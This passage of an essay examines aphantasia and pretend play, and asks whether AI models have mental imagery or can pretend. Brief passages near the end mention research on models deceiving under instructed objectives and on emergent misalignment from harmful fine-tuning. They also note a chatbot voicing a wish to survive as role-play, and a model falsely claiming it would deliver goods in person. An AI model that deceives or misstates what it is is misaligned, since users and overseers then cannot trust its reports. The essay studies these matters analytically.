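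Abdelrahman and colleagues report an emotional difference between the groups overall, not just for audio. If people with aphantasia were also less moved by the videos, a lack of pictures can't fully explain the difference, because the videos supplied the pictures. Some other difference between the groups might explain it, such as how readily people notice or report their feelings.

Kawaguchi, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues (2026), in *Aphantasia modulates immersion experience but not eye fixation patterns during story reading*, tracked the eyes of 8 people with aphantasia and 20 controls as they read two stories full of imagery. Both groups looked longer at words and phrases rich in sensory detail, but those with aphantasia again felt less immersed. They suggest that readers with aphantasia may form images without being conscious of them. However, with so few participants, the study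 could easily have missed a difference in eye movements between the groups. Both groups may also have lingered on sensory descriptions because these were unusual or hard to take in, whether or not the readers formed images.

### Fear and guilt about things that aren't happening

In 2021 Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson published a study that measured fear through people's physical responses rather than their reports of how they felt. Neuroscience News' *I Ain't Afraid of No Ghosts* describes how 22 people with aphantasia and 24 with imagery read short frightening scenarios on a screen, such as swimming in the sea as something dark appears in the waves. Electrodes measured their skin's electrical conductivity, which rises when people sweat from fear or excitement.

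As the stories became more frightening, skin conductance rose in the people with imagery but stayed almost flat in those with aphantasia. Frightening photographs produced a similar response in both groups, so the people with aphantasia could be frightened by what they saw. Reading about danger, however, seemed to have little effect on their bodies. This difference in response to the stories is the strongest evidence that something is missing when people follow a story without images.

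Some of the sweating in Wicken and colleagues' study may have come from the mental effort of forming images rather than from fear. In the study of audio and video stories, the controls' hearts beat faster during audio than during video, while the hearts of people with aphantasia beat at a similar rate during both. Abdelrahman and colleagues attribute the controls' faster heart rate to the effort of forming images.

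Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025), in *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, got a different result. They showed people pictures of a Christmas bauble and a banana box, and gave them an electric shock each time one of the two appeared. An hour later, the same people heard descriptions of the objects and tried to imagine them, without shocks. The procedure is a laboratory version of an anxiety treatment in which patients imagine what they fear until it frightens them less.

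The study compared 30 people with aphantasia, 44 people with ordinary imagery who imagined the objects with their eyes closed, and 31 more with ordinary imagery who imagined them while staring at a bright white screen, which was meant to disrupt their images. At first, people's skin responded more strongly when they thought about the object that had come with shocks. This difference had disappeared after ten attempts at imagining each object. The three groups did not differ reliably in the size of the difference or in how it faded.

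The people with aphantasia did *feel* less afraid, however. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their fear at about 14 on average, compared with 30 for the people who closed their eyes and 26 for those who faced the bright screen. The gap was present throughout the experiment, even in the first phase, when everyone was looking at real pictures, and a lack of imagery can't easily explain the gap in that phase. Monzel and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia may be less aware of what their bodies are doing.

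The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wicken and colleagues' participants had to work out an unfamiliar danger from words, whereas the words "banana box" could remind someone of a shock she had received an hour earlier. Images may matter more for working out the danger than for remembering the shock. The bright screen is also of limited use as a test, because people who looked at it did not report reliably fainter images than those who closed their eyes. The more important comparison, with aphantasia, shows that thinking about a feared object can affect the body without conscious images.

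In *Seeing is believing*, Ji, Radomsky and Andrade (2026) had 32 people with aphantasia and 48 with normal or vivid imagery write a sentence saying they hoped someone they loved was in a car accident, and then imagine the accident. The people with aphantasia felt less anxious and guilty than the others, had less sense of having done wrong and felt less urge to cancel out the sentence. But they judged the accident about as likely and as serious as the others did.

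Nobody in the experiment believed the accident had happened, but the people with aphantasia could still consider it and judge how bad it would be. This looks like cognitive imagining, though Kind could call it supposing. Their weaker guilt doesn't necessarily mean they are worse at pretending, because a child can pretend to crash a toy car without feeling guilty about the passengers.

### Remembering, looking ahead and understanding other people

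If people pretend by drawing on memory, what people with aphantasia remember matters. A 2022 study by Dawes and colleagues found that they gave fewer details than other people did, both when describing past events from their own lives and when imagining future ones, according to the British Psychological Society's *People with no mind’s eye have less vivid and detailed memories* (2022).

Individual accounts vary more than this suggests. Of Digard and colleagues' 52 respondents, 25 rated their memory for their own lives as poor, but 24 rated it good. Many said they lived in the present because they had trouble imagining the past or the future. One was content with this, writing "My brain is present. Everyone else is elsewhere." Another could remember the births of their children only by looking at a picture or a video.

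If general knowledge of tea parties is enough to pretend to have one, a poor memory for particular events needn't stop people from pretending. They might have trouble with a game about last summer's holiday, or invent fewer details about a journey they haven't taken, but they would still be pretending in both games.

The cognitive scientists Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman have a theory that might explain how someone could follow a pretend tea party without mental images. They compare the brain to video game software, in which one part works out how objects move and collide and another draws them on the screen. They propose that in aphantasia the first part works normally but the second doesn't. On this theory, someone with aphantasia could work out that the tea falls when a cup tips over, even though they don't picture it.

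The theory explains how people could pretend without visual images, but it doesn't show that they pretend without *any* imagery. A simulation of a falling liquid represents movement and position, so Phillips would presumably count it as spatial imagery.

In their reply, *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm*, Zeman, Digard and colleagues (2026) take up a question that Balaban and Ullman raise, which is why the brain would produce images if the simulation can do so much. Zeman and colleagues suggest that images help people share experiences and understand one another. People with aphantasia tend to remember their own lives as facts, to be less absorbed in fiction and to recognize other people's emotions more slowly. They also report less empathy in response to verbal descriptions, such as a friend's account of falling down the stairs. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* adds that people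 with better imagery report more empathy when they read a description, but not when they look at a picture. This suggests that mental images help people respond to what isn't in front of them.

Zeman and colleagues also mention a link between aphantasia and autism. Autistic children tend to pretend less, so any future study of pretend play would have to allow for this link. Otherwise researchers could mistake an effect of autism for an effect of lacking imagery.

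The proposal is plausible, but most of the evidence is correlational, and some of it is disputed. Zeman and colleagues cite the weaker bodily response to emotional stories, but Monzel, who co-wrote the reply, found normal skin responses in the study of imagined objects. Zeman and colleagues also acknowledge that imagery is neither necessary nor sufficient for empathy, and that many artists have aphantasia.

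One of those artists is Glen Keane, who drew Ariel for Disney's *The Little Mermaid*. The Conversation's *The art of aphantasia* explains that drawing something requires knowing how it looks or would look, which is different from picturing it. The psychologist Rudolf Arnheim observed that someone drawing from memory may deny having a picture in mind but keep correcting the drawing against some inner standard. Nanay could say that this standard is an unconscious image. But it might instead be an ability to recognize when a line is wrong, much as a person can tell that a friend has sung the wrong note without first imagining the right one.

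Some people with aphantasia also invent stories. One of Digard and colleagues' respondents wrote, "I can create stories. I just can't see anything." Others said they enjoyed designing things or composing music. These are again self-reports, and the quality of the stories wouldn't show whether images had helped produce them.

### Is absorption a requirement or a bonus?

Readers with aphantasia were less absorbed than others but remembered the story equally well, as one would expect if images help readers get involved in fiction but aren't necessary for following it. Similarly, someone who watches a thriller without the music can still follow the plot and may well enjoy it, though it might frighten her less.

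The findings can also support Kind, if the less absorbed readers merely understood the story. Stokes argued that understanding can't explain why readers feel for characters, and the readers with aphantasia felt less for them. Kind could say they felt less because they imagined less, or not at all. Their normal memory scores don't rule this out, since a person can understand and remember a newspaper article without imagining anything.

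But the reduced sympathy doesn't show that these readers imagined nothing, because they did feel *some* sympathy. If imagining required an image, and sympathy required imagining, readers who truly had no images should have felt no sympathy. A comparison of averages can't show whether any individual reader felt none. The most useful evidence would be a reader who has no images in any sense but still becomes deeply absorbed in a novel and worries about its characters. If such readers exist, Kind would have to say that people can have all the usual reactions to fiction without imagining it.

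For pretending, absorption matters even less. A father can keep a tea party going while bored, and an actor can give a good performance while thinking about her feet. The game masters who run *Dungeons & Dragons* from a list or from dots on graph paper are better evidence than absorption scores. If their reports are accurate, conscious visual imagery is not necessary for pretending.

People without visual imagery may still have other kinds. A game master may have a sense of where the dragon is without picturing its scales, and a player may imagine the feel of swinging a sword at it. Université Bourgogne Europe's *Aphantasia linked to abnormal brain responses to imagined and observed actions* summarizes research that found people with aphantasia are also worse at simulating movement, so we can't assume that imagined movement always replaces visual imagery. Pretending may not require imagined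 movement either, since someone who tilts a real plastic pot can feel its weight in her hand without imagining it.

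## Do AI models have anything like mental imagery?

Researchers who study aphantasia usually start by asking people whether they can picture things. Asking a language model would tell them very little, because it has learned from human writing how people describe the mind's eye and could describe one convincingly whether or not it had anything of the kind. Researchers have to look instead at how a model works and what it can do, and their answer will depend on what they mean by mental imagery.

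On Kind's view, a model has mental imagery only if it has experiences that seem image-like. On Nanay's view, it needs only a perceptual representation that no matching input directly triggers. The imagery debate of the 1970s suggests another definition, that a mental image has a picture-like format. A picture of a cup has parts that stand for the handle and the rim and are arranged much as the handle and the rim are, while the sentence "the handle is to the left of the rim" has no such arrangement.

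### What the models take in and produce

Some models learn from text alone. Others also take in pictures but answer in words. A few produce pictures, or internal substitutes for them, while working on a problem.

Most of the leading models of 2026 take in pictures and answer in words. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input and text output for all current Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same for that model. Gemini 3.6 Flash also accepts audio and video but answers in text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describes a reasoning model that returns pictures along with text, and Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes one that returns video with sound. These documents cover only inputs and outputs, so a model that answers in text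 might still form something image-like while producing its answer.

If mental imagery has to be an experience, a model can have it only if it has experiences, and nobody knows how to establish whether any model does. Being able to draw doesn't help show that it does, since a printer also produces pictures.

Nanay's definition distinguishes text-only models from models that accept pictures. A text-only model has never perceived anything, so it is unclear what would make any of its representations perceptual. A model that accepts pictures is a better candidate. It turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, and its *vision encoder* turns pictures into similar lists. If reading the words "green vertical stripes" produced much the same activity in the model as a picture of them, the model would have a perceptual representation with no picture to trigger it. Researchers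 could look for this as Chang and colleagues did in people, by training a program on the activity that pictures produce and testing it on the activity that descriptions produce. A match wouldn't be conclusive, because the shared activity might represent the idea of stripes and not how they look.

Similarly, a model that accepts audio could have something like auditory imagery, even if it had nothing like visual imagery.

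A model that draws a picture and then takes it back in as input is more like someone sketching than someone visualizing, because there is an actual picture. *Visual tokens* are closer to mental imagery. These are lists of numbers that a model produces while reasoning, in the form its vision encoder would use for a picture, without drawing one.

It is harder to say which models have a picture-like format. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, argue that models treat pictures as sequences of tokens, which lack the holistic character of human mental images. But a phone also stores a photograph as a sequence of numbers, and the photograph still counts as a picture because the phone uses those numbers to lay out coloured dots. Whether a model's format is picture-like depends on whether the model uses its numbers as a layout, which it could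 do even if they come in a sequence.

| | Learns from text alone | Also takes in pictures | Produces pictures or visual tokens while reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image-like experience** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Perceptual representation without a matching input** | Doubtful, since the model perceives nothing | Possible, if words can produce the activity that pictures produce | Likely for visual tokens; a drawing the model takes back in is more like a sketch on paper |
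| **Picture-like format** | No clear evidence | Possible for pictures it receives; uncertain for things it only reads about | Yes for drawings; uncertain for visual tokens |

### A D, a J and an umbrella

In a 1989 study of mental imagery, Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah asked people to imagine turning a capital D 90 degrees to the left and then attaching a capital J to the middle of its lower edge. The result looks like an umbrella. Finke later called such tasks "virtually impossible" without picture-like images.

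McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models 60 puzzles of this kind as written instructions. Twelve came from the 1989 study. The researchers wrote the other 48 so that the answers could not have been in the models' training data. In one of the new puzzles, two small o's sit side by side, a third rests on top of them, and a small v touches the bottom. Balloons, a bunch of flowers and ice cream are all reasonable answers.

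McCarty and Morales also tested 100 American adults online. Each person listened to recordings of 15 puzzles and had to answer without drawing anything. Many puzzles had several good answers, so another 376 people rated how well each answer fitted a picture of the finished figure, and the researchers combined these ratings with their own. The scores are therefore shares of the highest possible rating, not percentages of correct answers.

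People scored 54.7 percent on average. Three OpenAI models did better, with o3 scoring 64.1 percent, o3-Pro 66.6 and GPT-5 67.0. Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini did about as well as people, while older or cheaper models generally did worse. A later version of the paper, which gives averages out of 5, adds Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score at 3.65, compared with 2.85 for people.

McCarty and Morales suggest that the models succeeded by propositional reasoning, which means working with descriptions instead of pictures. The umbrella example shows how this could work. A capital D has a straight left side and a curved right side. Turning it to the left puts the straight side at the bottom and the curve on top, which makes a dome. A dome with a hook hanging from the middle is an umbrella. Someone could reach the answer by writing down these steps, without picturing any of them.

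Two other results fit this explanation. The best OpenAI models scored higher when they did more reasoning before answering, which let them work through descriptions at greater length. When o3 had to generate a picture at each step, its score fell to 55.4 percent. The second result is weaker evidence, because a separate image generator made the pictures and may have got them wrong.

McCarty and Morales think people may be able to solve the puzzles by propositional reasoning too. In their sample, people with more vivid imagery did no better than others, and three participants with very low vividness scores ranked around the middle or higher. But three people are too few to show much, and how a machine does something is poor evidence of how people do it. For example, many people picture columns of digits when they multiply, though a calculator can multiply without doing so.

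### Did the models learn this from words?

The successful models received only text in this experiment, but McCarty and Morales acknowledge that developers now train models on pictures as well, though they argue that the resulting representations aren't visual. They also infer from the low cost of the answers that the models weren't secretly generating pictures. They seem right that the models produced no finished pictures, but something the models had learned from pictures could still have become active when they read about a D.

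A model that has never received a picture would be a better test. McCarty and Morales tried some *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, including some text-only ones, and all of them scored below people. The text-only models may have done worse than people because they were weaker in general, not because they lacked pictures, but the study doesn't show that learning from text alone is enough to match people at this task.

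McCarty and Morales also suggest that the models might use spatial imagery, keeping track of where the J is in relation to the D without representing how either letter looks. They cite Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who found that text-only models can acquire representations of spatial concepts. If the models do use spatial imagery, they would have something like what Phillips thinks most people with aphantasia have.

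People and models can also get equal scores by different methods. In *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* (2026), a conference abstract, McCarty and Morales report that people and models made radically different mistakes on many of the puzzles. The models tended to agree with one another more than people did, though individual people's answers often got higher ratings. Both people and models sometimes went wrong partway through. For example, someone who gets the proportions wrong can mistake a balloon with a string and a bow for a stick figure. The differences between people's and models' answers suggest that they solve the puzzles differently, but don't show which of them, if either, uses images.

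### Puzzles that are harder to put into words

A task is a good test of imagery only if it can't be done any other way. Psychologists could reasonably assume this about the umbrella puzzle when they gave it to people, who had to keep everything in their heads. The assumption is much less safe for a language model, which can write hundreds of words of notes before answering.

If models rely on descriptions, they should do worse when a scene is hard to describe, and several studies have found that they do. *Hyperphantasia* (2025) uses four kinds of visualization puzzle to test models that accept pictures, and reports that they do much worse than people.

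Hayashi and Hirata gave GPT-5.2 a rotation test. It received pictures of a stack of cubes and three alternatives, and had to say which alternative was *not* the same stack turned around. It was right half the time, compared with about 79 percent for people. When given a tool that could turn each stack and return a picture of the new view, it scored between 50 and 62.5 percent over ten runs.

The model used the tool but went back to describing the stacks in words, for instance as a flat square of four cubes with a fifth underneath, and never turned one stack until it matched another. When Hayashi and Hirata let it reset every stack to the same standard position, its best score rose to 97.5 percent. So it could compare two pictures from the same angle, but it couldn't make much use of the tool to bring them to that angle.

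Hayashi and Hirata call this failure "functional aphantasia" only as a metaphor, but the metaphor is misleading because people with aphantasia usually do well at mental rotation. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

*MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) compared words and pictures more directly. In one of its puzzles, the solver has to move vehicles in a crowded car park so that a red one can leave. The vehicles stand at odd angles, which makes the scene awkward to describe. Models did much worse than people when given the puzzle as a picture. But when given the exact coordinates and dimensions of every vehicle instead, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people do with the picture.

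This is better evidence than the umbrella puzzle that models can do an imagery task without imagery, because the coordinates and some geometry were enough. It also means that failing with the picture doesn't show a lack of imagery. The models may have misread the picture, in which case even excellent imagery would have started from the wrong layout of the car park.

### Reasoning with drawings and visual tokens

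Engineers have also tried to give models imagery deliberately, for example by having them draw as they reason. One such model, ThinkMorph, was trained on worked examples that mix text with pictures. It produces "thought images" the same size as the original picture, refining each in 49 steps. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) tests it on tasks including mazes and jigsaws.

Another approach uses visual tokens. *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) introduces Mirage, a system trained in two stages. The first stage brings its visual tokens closer to the representations of real pictures and teaches it to write the accompanying text. In the second stage, the tokens are no longer trained to resemble those representations, and the model learns to use them in producing its answer. *LanteRn* (2026) describes a similar system, which is trained to make its internal states match the output of its vision encoder.

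Zeller and colleagues tested both approaches on the car park. They trained a model with the Mirage method on 200 examples at each of five difficulty levels. At the second and third levels, it beat the models that reasoned only in text, but at the hardest level it was close to chance. It did little better than the same model trained on the puzzle with text alone, so most of its improvement probably came from practice on the puzzle. The versions of Gemini that drew pictures while solving it usually did worse than the versions that used only words.

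Bad drawings explain part of this. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the models' own drawings with correct ones, scores rose, but the models still made poor use of the correct drawings on most of the puzzles. Their words and drawings also seemed poorly connected. Even at the easiest level of the car park puzzle, about half of the problems a model solved were ones it could solve only in words or only in pictures.

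*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that replacing the early visual tokens with meaningless dummy tokens did not change recent models' accuracy. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also altered the tokens and found that they hardly helped. The first paper attributes this to the training examples. The intermediate pictures usually added little to the original picture, so the models learned to ignore them. After training on examples in which the intermediate step helped, models did come to depend on the tokens.

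Newer systems seem to make better use of visual tokens. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method that rewards visual tokens for preserving the relevant parts of a picture. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.7 percent across five tasks, which was the best result among the visual-token methods compared but not a gain over reasoning in words. The method also improved models with up to 235 billion parameters, and the answers depended more on the visual tokens that the model attended to most.

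Visual tokens come close to fitting Nanay's definition. Training makes them resemble the vision encoder's output, and the scene they represent, such as the car park after the next move, isn't in the input. But the early ones didn't affect the answer, so they would fail Monzel and colleagues' stricter test, which requires an effect on behaviour.

### Positions without pictures

In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) gave a small text-only model, Qwen3-1.7B, a way to represent space without pictures. They were partly inspired by how well people with aphantasia do at spatial tasks. The model stores each object in a "workspace" as five numbers for its position, angle and size, and another 32 for its outline. To move a triangle to the right, it increases the number for horizontal position.

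The model could answer without the workspace by doing the sums in words. For example, a triangle that starts at −0.6 and moves 0.8 to the right ends up at 0.2. Magnan and Kozlowski therefore block the model's access to all the earlier text just before it answers, so that it can use only the workspace and the question. They can also overwrite the workspace with zeros or random values and check that the answers go wrong. They report that the model does depend on the workspace, a dependence that was not shown for the early visual tokens.

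The model could also give a croissant a suitable shape, although "croissant" was not among the 2,840 nouns that Magnan and Kozlowski had matched with simple outlines. It compares a new noun with those nouns and blends the outlines of the most similar ones. So the model had learned something from text about which things are alike in shape, but people had supplied the shapes.

The workspace is not a picture, because nothing in it is laid out like a triangle or a croissant. It probably doesn't meet Nanay's definition either, because the model has no senses whose activity the numbers could resemble. Phillips might count it as spatial imagery, because he uses the term broadly. If he did, a text-only model could have one kind of mental imagery with about 76 million extra parameters, though so far only for flat shapes.

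### If models experience nothing

If no AI model experiences anything, then on Kind's view none has mental imagery, however well it draws or rotates cubes. AI models could still have image-like representations. Engineers can train a model's internal states to resemble the states that pictures produce, and they can check the resemblance without knowing whether the model experiences anything. Researchers debate the same possibility in people with aphantasia, who might have unconscious images.

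It is therefore hard to show that an AI system has no imagery, except by definition. Showing that it lacks conscious imagery requires a reason to think it isn't conscious, and showing that it lacks perceptual representations requires examining its internal activity, which outside researchers can rarely do with the leading models. McCarty and Morales tested o3 on their puzzles, but they had no access to its parameters or architecture, and they say they can't explain why it did so well.

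## Would a model without imagery be unable to pretend?

Suppose someone asks a text-only model to play a grieving widow, and it writes "I have not slept since the funeral." There was no funeral, the model has never had a husband, and it doesn't sleep. If a student improvised the same line in a drama class, we would readily say she was pretending.

It would be hard to show that the model has no imagery, but a model that has received only text is the most likely to lack it. Suppose this one has no imagery of any kind, not even a sense of where the coffin stood. If pretending requires imagery, the model can't be pretending to be a widow, but the main theories disagree about what pretending requires.

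### The widow's line on five theories

If pretending requires imagining in Kind's sense, with an image that the person experiences, the model isn't pretending. By the same reasoning, a person with no imagery in any sensory modality couldn't pretend either. If she ran a game of *Dungeons & Dragons* and had an innkeeper's widow say the line, her players would be wrong to think she was pretending. That is hard to believe, though Kind can avoid this conclusion by denying that pretending requires imagining in her sense.

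Someone could also hold that pretending requires imagining in Nanay's sense, which is supposing something and filling it in with imagery, conscious or not. On that view, the model could suppose that it was a widow but couldn't pretend to be one. Nanay's evidence that language triggers imagery wouldn't show that the model has any, because that evidence comes from human brains, and a text-only model has no visual cortex for words to activate.

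The example is also a problem for Nanay, who argues that only imagery could fill in the details. If the user asks the widow to go on, she may mention that her husband's coat is still on its hook, or that she keeps cooking for two. Neither detail follows logically from her being a widow. If the model has no imagery, something else supplied them. Nanay could reply that these details don't count as elaboration, but he would need a reason other than the lack of imagery.

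On Nichols and Stich's account, the premise that the speaker has just lost her husband goes into the possible world box, along with general knowledge, such as the fact that bereaved people often sleep badly. The line about the funeral could come from the premise and this knowledge without any mental image. But to pretend, the model would also need to keep the premise separate from what it believes, and to want to behave roughly as a widow would.

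A model without imagery can't pretend by letting an image guide its movements, as Van Leeuwen's child does when she ducks an invisible sword. But pretending in text doesn't require such movements, and Van Leeuwen doesn't say that every pretender needs such an image.

For Langland-Hassan, the model would have to intentionally make its text resemble a widow's words, while believing that it isn't a widow and won't become one by writing. He adopts the philosopher Fred Dretske's slogan, "If you can't make one, you don't know how it works", and offers recipes for imagination whose ingredients are beliefs, desires and intentions. He thinks engineers already have rough recipes for something like belief and inference, and so have an inkling of how to build something that imagines.

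| Theory | What it requires of the model | Does lack of imagery block it? | What else is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind's image condition, if pretending needs imagining** | An image or imagined feeling that it experiences | Yes | Whether the model experiences anything |
| **Nanay's view, if pretending needs imagining** | A supposition filled in with imagery, conscious or not | Yes | Whether words alone could do the filling in |
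| **Possible world box** | A premise kept apart from its beliefs, and a desire to act on it | No | Whether it has beliefs and desires, and keeps the premise apart |
| **Image-guided action** | An image that guides what it does, and an attitude of treating the scene as fictional | Only for this way of pretending | Whether it treats anything as fictional |
| **Belief and intention** | An intention to sound like a widow, and a belief that it isn't one | No | Whether it has intentions and beliefs |

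If a theory of pretending doesn't require imagery, the model's ability to pretend depends on whether it believes or intends anything, and whether it distinguishes the widow's situation from its own.

### Who would be doing the pretending?

Much of the later debate starts from the answer in Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds's *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A language model estimates which word or part of a word is likely to come next. Developers can turn it into a chatbot by starting the text with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample conversation, which the model then continues in the same style. Shanahan and his co-authors call this playing the part of the assistant. They hold that "it is role-play all the way down" because a chatbot, unlike a human actor, has no beliefs or plans of its own.

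"Role Play with Large Language Models" compares the chatbot to an improviser. If a user asks it to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it may not settle on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. Similarly, when the chatbot plays a widow, nothing may settle whether her husband was ill or fell off a ladder until a later line mentions it. This needn't count against pretending, since a human improviser may not have decided either. On this account, though, nothing in the model believes or intends anything, so nothing in it meets Langland-Hassan's definition of pretending.

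Calling the widow "role-play" doesn't establish that the model is pretending. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, point out that "role-play" has become a technical term in this debate and has little to do with what psychologists call pretend play. They report that Summerfield and colleagues think it makes no sense to speak of a model pretending, because there is no underlying agent to do the pretending.

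*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) connects the doubt about models' intentions to the number of roles they can play, and compares a model to an accomplished actor who can be an autocrat, a gangster or a charlatan on request. But the comparison works against the doubt, because an actor has her own intentions whichever role she plays. If a model has no intentions, its ability to play many roles doesn't explain why.

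Shanahan's position later softened. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he is still wary of attributing beliefs to simple chatbots, but allows that such talk will become more legitimate as developers enhance them, and that the same is true, to a degree, of goals and intentions. A chatbot that professed a desire to survive would still be merely playing a role, though a longer life and a lasting memory might bring it closer to having that desire. The widow's line requires much less than a desire to survive, since an intention to do what the user asked would be enough.

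In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) add a character between the model and the widow. On their account, a model first learns to simulate the many kinds of people and machines that appear in its training text. Developers then refine one of these characters, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. Marks and his co-authors hesitate to attribute beliefs and goals to the model, but they think it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant.

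The widow is then a role played within another role, the Assistant. She isn't pretending to be bereaved, because in her story she is bereaved. The Assistant fits Langland-Hassan's definition of pretending much better, since it means to sound like a widow and takes itself to be an AI. But if the Assistant is only a character, it pretends only within a fiction, as Hamlet pretends to be mad within the play, where the person who really pretends is the actor. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model is like an actor with purposes of its own or more like a simulation engine that has none.

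Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers to talk about a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of a particular conversation. It has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which Berger and Dung explain as states we attribute to a system because doing so helps predict and explain its behavior, whether or not the states are real beliefs and desires. They also report a way to distinguish playing a character from being one in this sense: if a system never drops a character, it has that character's quasi-beliefs. By this test, the model is only playing the widow, since it drops her as soon as the user asks for help with a spreadsheet. It returns to being the Assistant after almost every role.

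So on Chalmers's view, the Assistant could at least quasi-pretend to be a widow. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that having a belief is just being predictable in this way, so they could call this pretending rather than quasi-pretending.

### A prop in the user's game

Perhaps only the user is pretending. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and that users make believe that they mean something. People often use make-believe for practical purposes. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) gives the example of a friend who tells you to look at Orion's belt. She uses the story of a hunter only to direct your attention to some stars. Likewise, a user who asks a chatbot about trains may make believe that it is telling her something, in order to learn when the train leaves.

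On this view, only the user is pretending. She uses the widow's line as a girl uses a plastic pot at a pretend tea party. The user makes believe both that something is speaking to her and that the speaker is a widow.

*Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects to Mallory's theory on the grounds that, if all scientific theories are fictions in the same sense, there is no longer any point in distinguishing what is asserted literally from what is asserted only in a fiction. The widow's case has a simpler difficulty, since the user's make-believe doesn't tell us what the model is doing. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two people, Roberta and Callum, playing *Dungeons & Dragons*. Callum makes believe that Roberta is the Ruthless Queen, and Roberta pretends to be her. He would explain Roberta's behaviour by her desire to keep the game going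 and her beliefs about how the Queen acts. If Roberta left a recording in her chair, Callum could go on making believe, but she would no longer be playing. The model may be pretending, like Roberta, or it may only support the user's make-believe, like the recording.

### Does the model believe or intend anything?

Some philosophers doubt that a text-only model can think at all. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) traces this doubt to Aristotle and to Aquinas, who held that nothing is in the intellect that wasn't first in the senses. If they were right, the model couldn't even suppose that it was a widow, so whether it had imagery would hardly matter.

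In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this worry fails. One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 and D6. Nobody gave the model the rules or described the board, but a simple program could tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The model had evidently learned something about the board from the moves.

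Representing a board isn't the same as believing something about it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that beliefs are a distinct kind of representation with their own standards of correctness. A belief that a square is black is mistaken if the square is white, but a supposition that it is black isn't. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether they are disposed to act in the stable, goal-directed way that beliefs and desires require. Nanay would be less troubled by this gap, because he distrusts the everyday words "belief", "desire" and "imagination" and prefers to ask what a system represents.

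Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it helps to attribute beliefs to models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas, asking it to judge, for example, whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, or whether another player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case they asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, offers of a bet and practical decisions. They checked whether a single number for how strongly the model believed something could predict the answers they had held back.

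For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how the best models behave, and an interpretationist requires nothing more. But the experiment tested what models take to be true when someone asks them directly. It didn't test whether they still take it to be true while playing a widow.

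Intentions are harder to establish. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that experiments can show how an objective in a model's instructions leads it to deceive. But it adds that no known experiment has shown that such an objective belongs to the model itself, because the model's training and instructions are enough to explain its behavior.

A pretender has to intend to act like the character, but the idea may not have to be his own. Tom Hanks yelled at the volleyball because it was in the script, and a shop assistant may play Father Christmas because his manager insists. But Hanks took the job for his own reasons, and it isn't clear that a model takes on an instruction in any comparable way, so its intentions are in more doubt than its beliefs.

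### Does it grasp that there was no funeral?

A Claude model running a vending machine business once told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues explain that models draw on human characters from their training text when they play the Assistant. They don't report that anyone asked for a character in a blazer, so this looks like a mistake rather than pretending. The sentence is no less plausible than the widow's, but hers would be pretense if the model somehow registers that it isn't true.

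A model might also make the opposite mistake and treat a real widow's email as the start of a story. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, and that their beliefs are far less stable than those of people or animals.

The most relevant experiment is in Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether. They used truth probes, simple programs that learn to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. If playing Darwin changed only what the model said, the probes should give nearly the same readings as before.

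Llama 3.3 70B, a text-only model, took on the characters completely when given a detailed prompt, but prompting barely changed the probe results. After training on 300 answers in a character's voice, the false claims moved only 0.05 on the probe scale, where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the trained model stood by the character's false beliefs only 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the character's true beliefs. It often took back a false claim while staying in character.

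Other kinds of training had larger effects. After a more thorough form of character training, the same model defended the false beliefs 62 percent of the time, and the beliefs moved 0.12 on the scale. The largest movement, 0.28, came from "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that in ordinary role-play the model is playing a character "it knows it is playing".

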